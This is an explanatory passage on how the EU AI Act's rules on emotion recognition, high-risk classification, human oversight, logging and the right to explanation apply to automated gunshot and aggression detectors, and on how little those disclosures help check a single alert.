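The EU AI Act treats software that infers emotions or intentions from a person's face, voice or movements as high-risk, and bans inferring emotions in schools and workplaces except for medical or safety reasons. But merely detecting a raised voice or an arm movement does not count as emotion recognition. An aggression detector that reports "raised arms" may therefore fall outside rules that would apply if it reported "anger", even if staff respond to both alerts in the same way.

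A company can also argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. This exception may appeal to companies whose reviewers check every alert, but it does not apply to systems that profile people.

The duties for these listed uses were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027.

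### Descriptions of a system and evidence for an alert

Most of the required disclosures would give the analyst general information about the detector, but few would help establish whether the event reported in a particular alert took place.

| Duty under the AI Act | What the analyst or affected person receives | Use in checking one alert |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (Articles 13 and 15) | The detector's purpose, tested accuracy and known limits | Helps the analyst decide how much weight to give the alert, but adds no evidence about the event |
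| Information for interpreting the output (Article 13) | Guidance on what a score or indicator means | Useful if it leads to evidence the analyst can inspect |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | The ability to disregard or reverse an output, and awareness of automation bias | Lets the analyst act on a doubt, but doesn't settle it |
| Competent staff (Article 26) | Training, support and authority for the person who oversees the system | Makes a proper check more likely |
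| Automatic logs (Articles 12 and 26) | Records of the system's operation, kept for at least six months | Can help reconstruct what happened, but need not include the recording |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | The system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Comes after the decision and may not include the calculation |

The instructions for use would be most valuable if they stated precision under local conditions. The Act requires accuracy figures but leaves companies some choice about which to report, so a company might report only the share of known gunshots its detector recognises.

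It also requires information that helps explain an output only "where applicable", and sets no test of whether that information reflects how the system produced the output. An inspector might accept a heat map with a clear guide to its colours even if the highlighted region had little effect on the score.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias and requires providers to design systems so that the people who oversee them can remain aware of it. It doesn't require providers to measure how often those people reject false alerts. Awareness may not help much if a reviewer has only a two-second recording and one minute to decide.

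When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, the Act requires at least two competent people to verify the identification separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. No such rule applies to an alert for a gun or a fight. A second reviewer would add little if both reviewers heard the same ambiguous bang, so a similar rule for event detectors would also have to require different evidence, such as footage from a second camera or a call to the school office.

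A person seriously affected by a decision has the right to an explanation from the organisation that used the system. In a case like that of Rios, police might explain that an alert had reported five shots and that an analyst had changed the shots' location after removing echoes. This would reveal that a person had intervened, which some defendants now learn only in court. The explanation would not necessarily include which echoes the analyst removed, and national or EU law can restrict the right further.

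Public authorities can demand more than the people affected can, including a provider's documentation and the data used for training and testing. They can also obtain the source code if other tests have proved insufficient and they need it to assess whether the system complies with the law. But they must protect trade secrets, so a defendant might learn that a detector had passed an inspection without seeing the results that bear on the alert in the case.
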